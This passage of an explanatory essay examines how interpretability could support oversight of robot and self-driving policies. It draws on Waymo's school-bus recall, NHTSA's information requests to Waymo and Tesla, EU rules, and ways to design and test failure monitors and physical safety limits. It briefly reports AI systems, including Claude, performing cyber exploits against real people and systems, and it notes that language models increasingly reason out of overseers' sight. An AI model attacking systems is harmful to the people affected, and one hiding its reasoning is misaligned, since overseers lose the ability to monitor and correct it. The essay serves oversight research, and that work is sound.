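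Waymo explains the fault in terms of two named functions and doesn't mention activations. Engineers can explain a fault this way when they can read each function's result separately.

A later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

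The car had stopped correctly, and the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The network's activations could still help explain why the car then moved off. If a probe showed that the network still represented the stop arms as extended at that point, investigators could ask why the assistant's answer outweighed that information. If the probe found no representation of the stop arms, the car's perception would be at fault as well.

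On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was complete. Chen (2026) also reports the inquiry in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The count suggests that the fault Waymo found was not the only one. It doesn't alone show that the fix failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and almost a year has passed since the fix.

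### What investigators ask for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video starting at least 30 seconds before each violation, including video of any remote assistance. It also asked for the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users to be drawn alongside the video. If this did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo was to add views of perception, planning or anything else that influenced the decision.

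NHTSA sent Tesla two letters about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives while a human supervises. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) covers red lights and wrong lanes, and *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers crashes in poor visibility. The table matches some of the requests with the closest method from interpretability research.

| What NHTSA asked for | From | Closest interpretability method |
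| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned paths, drawn alongside the video | Waymo | none needed, since the path is an output |
| What the system perceived, and whether it was right | Tesla | linear probes |
| Other elements that influenced the decision | Waymo | patching and ablation |
| Size and samples of the training data | Tesla | tracing behaviour to training examples |
| Alarm thresholds, with counts of true and false alarms | Tesla | evaluation of failure monitors |

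None of the three letters mentions activations or weights. NHTSA could probably demand them, because it defines "document" to include electronic records of any kind. A company that doesn't answer risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day.

Outsiders can read NHTSA's questions in the letters but can rarely see the replies. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions but omits the company's answers.

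NHTSA's requests about perception suit a system that produces a list of the signs and lights it has detected. Most VLAs produce no such list. An investigator would have to reconstruct it with probes, which can decode facts that the policy doesn't use, as happened with the forecasting models. To learn what the policy relied on, the investigator would also need to rerun it on the recorded input while changing its activations.

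Investigators can recompute a policy's activations later if they have the camera image, the instruction and the exact weights. For a policy that uses flow matching, they also need the noise sample. Storing every activation is impractical. OpenVLA has 256 image positions, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a single time step takes 67 megabytes at two bytes per number. The uncompressed camera image takes 0.15 megabytes.

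Companies would have to keep old weights for a long time. Waymo replaced the faulty software within three months of its release, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Even ordinary vehicle data can be difficult to read or collect. An extension record published by NHTSA (2026) shows that Tesla needed extra time to convert vehicle logs and video into a readable format. In a letter, Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can disable the car's data connection, which prevents Tesla from automatically receiving data about the crash.

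### An alarm that came too late

Tesla's alarm for poor visibility is the closest case in these records to the failure monitors researchers have built for robots. FSD relies on cameras alone, and part of its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave no alert until immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an update to the alarm might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

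In its follow-up letter of July 2026, NHTSA asks for much the same measurements as the studies of robot monitors. It requests counts of true and false alarms, the thresholds, and ten random training examples for each condition that triggers the alarm. It also asks how much time passes between fog or glare coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver getting a warning. NHTSA also asks about the "confidence value" that triggers each alert, so the alarm may depend on a number that a network computes. The letter doesn't establish whether the alarm uses activations or only the image.

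An accurate alarm also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why.

### What the rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, including robots. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must make it possible to record data on the decisions of safety software and keep the data for a year. Where relevant, these machines must also communicate to their operators, in a form they can understand, what they are going to do and why. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to receive information and stop the machine remotely. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law,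 adds that a third party must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a policy whose weights stay fixed after training. The duty to record decisions also applies to safety software, so a policy that works behind a conventional safety controller might leave no record of its own decisions. A policy that writes out its plans could meet the duty to explain, but the regulation provides no test of whether the stated reason is the real one, and the experiments on written plans showed that it often isn't.

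The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically, give output that their users can interpret, and allow a person to override or stop them. An assessor who has exhausted other ways of checking a system can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in eight listed areas. They start in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties that apply to a particular robot depend on the product law that covers it, and road vehicles fall mainly under separate approval rules.

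ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and one for the installation around it. The 2025 edition limits the force and pressure with which a robot may touch a person. These limits apply to the robot's motion, whatever kind of program generates the commands.

### One second of committed motion

People who doubt that anyone can supervise a robot's decisions often cite speed. At 50 commands per second, a chunk of 50 actions commits the robot to one second of motion, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres. A person needs a large fraction of a second to notice a problem and react, so nobody can approve each chunk before the robot carries it out.

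Software is fast enough to monitor the agent between commands, since the progress probe described earlier needs only a small fraction of the 20 milliseconds available. Detection is delayed mostly because many failures become detectable only late in an episode.

A designer can also have the robot replan more often, so that it commits to less motion at a time. π0 takes about 100 milliseconds to generate a chunk, the time it takes to execute five commands, so it could in principle replan after every fifth command. The hand would then move only 5 centimetres per plan. π0-FAST takes 750 milliseconds, so it could replan only about every 38 commands. But frequent replanning may make the arm waver between two equally good routes.

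A company can delay a chatbot's answer without harm until a check has finished, but it can't always pause a robot or a car safely. A robot arm can often pause over a table, but a walking robot may fall, and a stationary car can obstruct an ambulance. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from a function meant to prevent that kind of obstruction.

However, more time doesn't guarantee better supervision. In Austin, the car stood still while waiting for the remote assistant, but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

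### Harm, unreadable output and scarce evidence

A robot can injure someone permanently. Language models that act as agents can also do lasting damage, so the difference is one of degree. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyber exploits by AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, against real people and systems. Irreversible harm still makes research on robots harder, because a monitor like SAFE learns from failed runs, and developers can't stage hundreds of collisions with pedestrians to train one. They have to use simulated failures, near misses or methods that need only successful runs.

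A robot arm that takes seven numbers per command and 50 commands per second receives 350 numbers every second, and no supervisor could make sense of that list. The same numbers are easy to check when they are drawn as a path over the camera image, and NHTSA asked Waymo for this kind of picture. A person who knows nothing about the network can see that a path crosses a child's route. The picture shows much less about the purpose of a movement, because an arm reaching for a knife follows nearly the same path whether it is about to slice bread or hand the knife to a toddler.

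Experiments on real robots are slow. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 400 trials, which is more than 13 hours if each trial and reset takes two minutes. Grant and colleagues' simulations ran at about 42 episodes per GPU-hour, so 400 episodes would take under ten GPU-hours. Simulation avoids most of this robot time, but researchers still have to confirm important results on real machines. This obstacle is largely specific to robots, because researchers can often test a language model in the form people use.

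Lack of data is a bigger problem for robot arms than for cars. DROID contains about 75,000 episodes, which is tiny compared with the text that language models learn from. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Oversight, however, is short of labelled failures. NHTSA counted nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA thinks crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

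Some of this work can start from training data instead. One of the methods that Agia develops traces a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most. It uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without training the policy again. In their standard form, removing demonstration z from a set of n changes a performance measure J by about

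(1/n) ∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇J is the gradient of performance with respect to the weights, ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Engineers can use the result to remove bad demonstrations, even if they don't know what any activation means.

Robots also differ in their bodies, so a probe for the height of one arm's gripper may be useless on another arm with different joints and cameras. Nobody has shown that a failure detector transfers between such arms. Even cars of the same model can differ. In 2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, which changed the input to its software. Language models have a similar problem, because feature dictionaries are generally specific to one model and may need retraining after an update. Waymo's August release used the same vehicles and sensors as the previous version,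 but a change in one prediction method was enough to produce new behaviour. For a fleet of identical vehicles, updates are therefore the bigger problem.

### What is easier with a machine that moves

Supervisors of robots can measure much of what they care about, whereas no instrument measures whether a chatbot's advice is honest. Encoders measure joint angles, force sensors detect contact, and simulators provide the true position of every object. Evidence can also come from outside the company that built the machine. The school bus in Austin, for example, had its own cameras, including ones that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms.

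A robot's actions also have few dimensions, so simple limits can cover all of them. Suppose a laser scanner monitors the floor around a robot arm, and a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop, the person covers 0.64 metres, and the arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. The total is 0.89 metres, so a scanner that triggers a stop at 0.9 metres prevents contact with about a centimetre to spare. A real installation would add a margin for measurement errors.

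This calculation doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even if the network has memorised its movements, misinterpreted its instruction or been maliciously edited, as long as the policy can't override the stop. Force limits work the same way when people and robots have to share a space, and collision checks can reject a planned path before the arm moves. Overseers of language models have comparable barriers, such as restricted permissions and isolated computers, but they have no equivalent formula for determining whether a text is safe for its reader.

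Conventional barriers, such as collision checks and force limits, fail when the harm depends on a movement's context. Waymo pointed out that its sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while its cars drove past school buses. Those movements would have passed a collision check because the road was clear, but they were wrong because a child might step out and the law requires drivers to wait. Similarly, a force limit won't stop a care robot from gently handing someone the wrong medicine.

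For such mistakes, overseers of robots and of language models both need to know what the system has recognised and what it is trying to do. Language-model developers have more experience using internal signals in deployed systems. Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on translating internal activity into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neither Waymo's recall report nor NHTSA's letters mention an equivalent for cars, although a company could use one without publishing it. Lindsey also warns that newer language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the advantage of readable output may be shrinking.

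Researchers could use Waymo's recordings to test an internal monitor directly on a deployed system. They could rerun the old software on encounters with stopped school buses and check whether a probe for the extended stop arm, combined with the planned path, would have raised an alarm before the car moved off. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each vehicle has met a stopped school bus. Researchers could use that number to calculate how often the monitor would stop a car that was behaving correctly.
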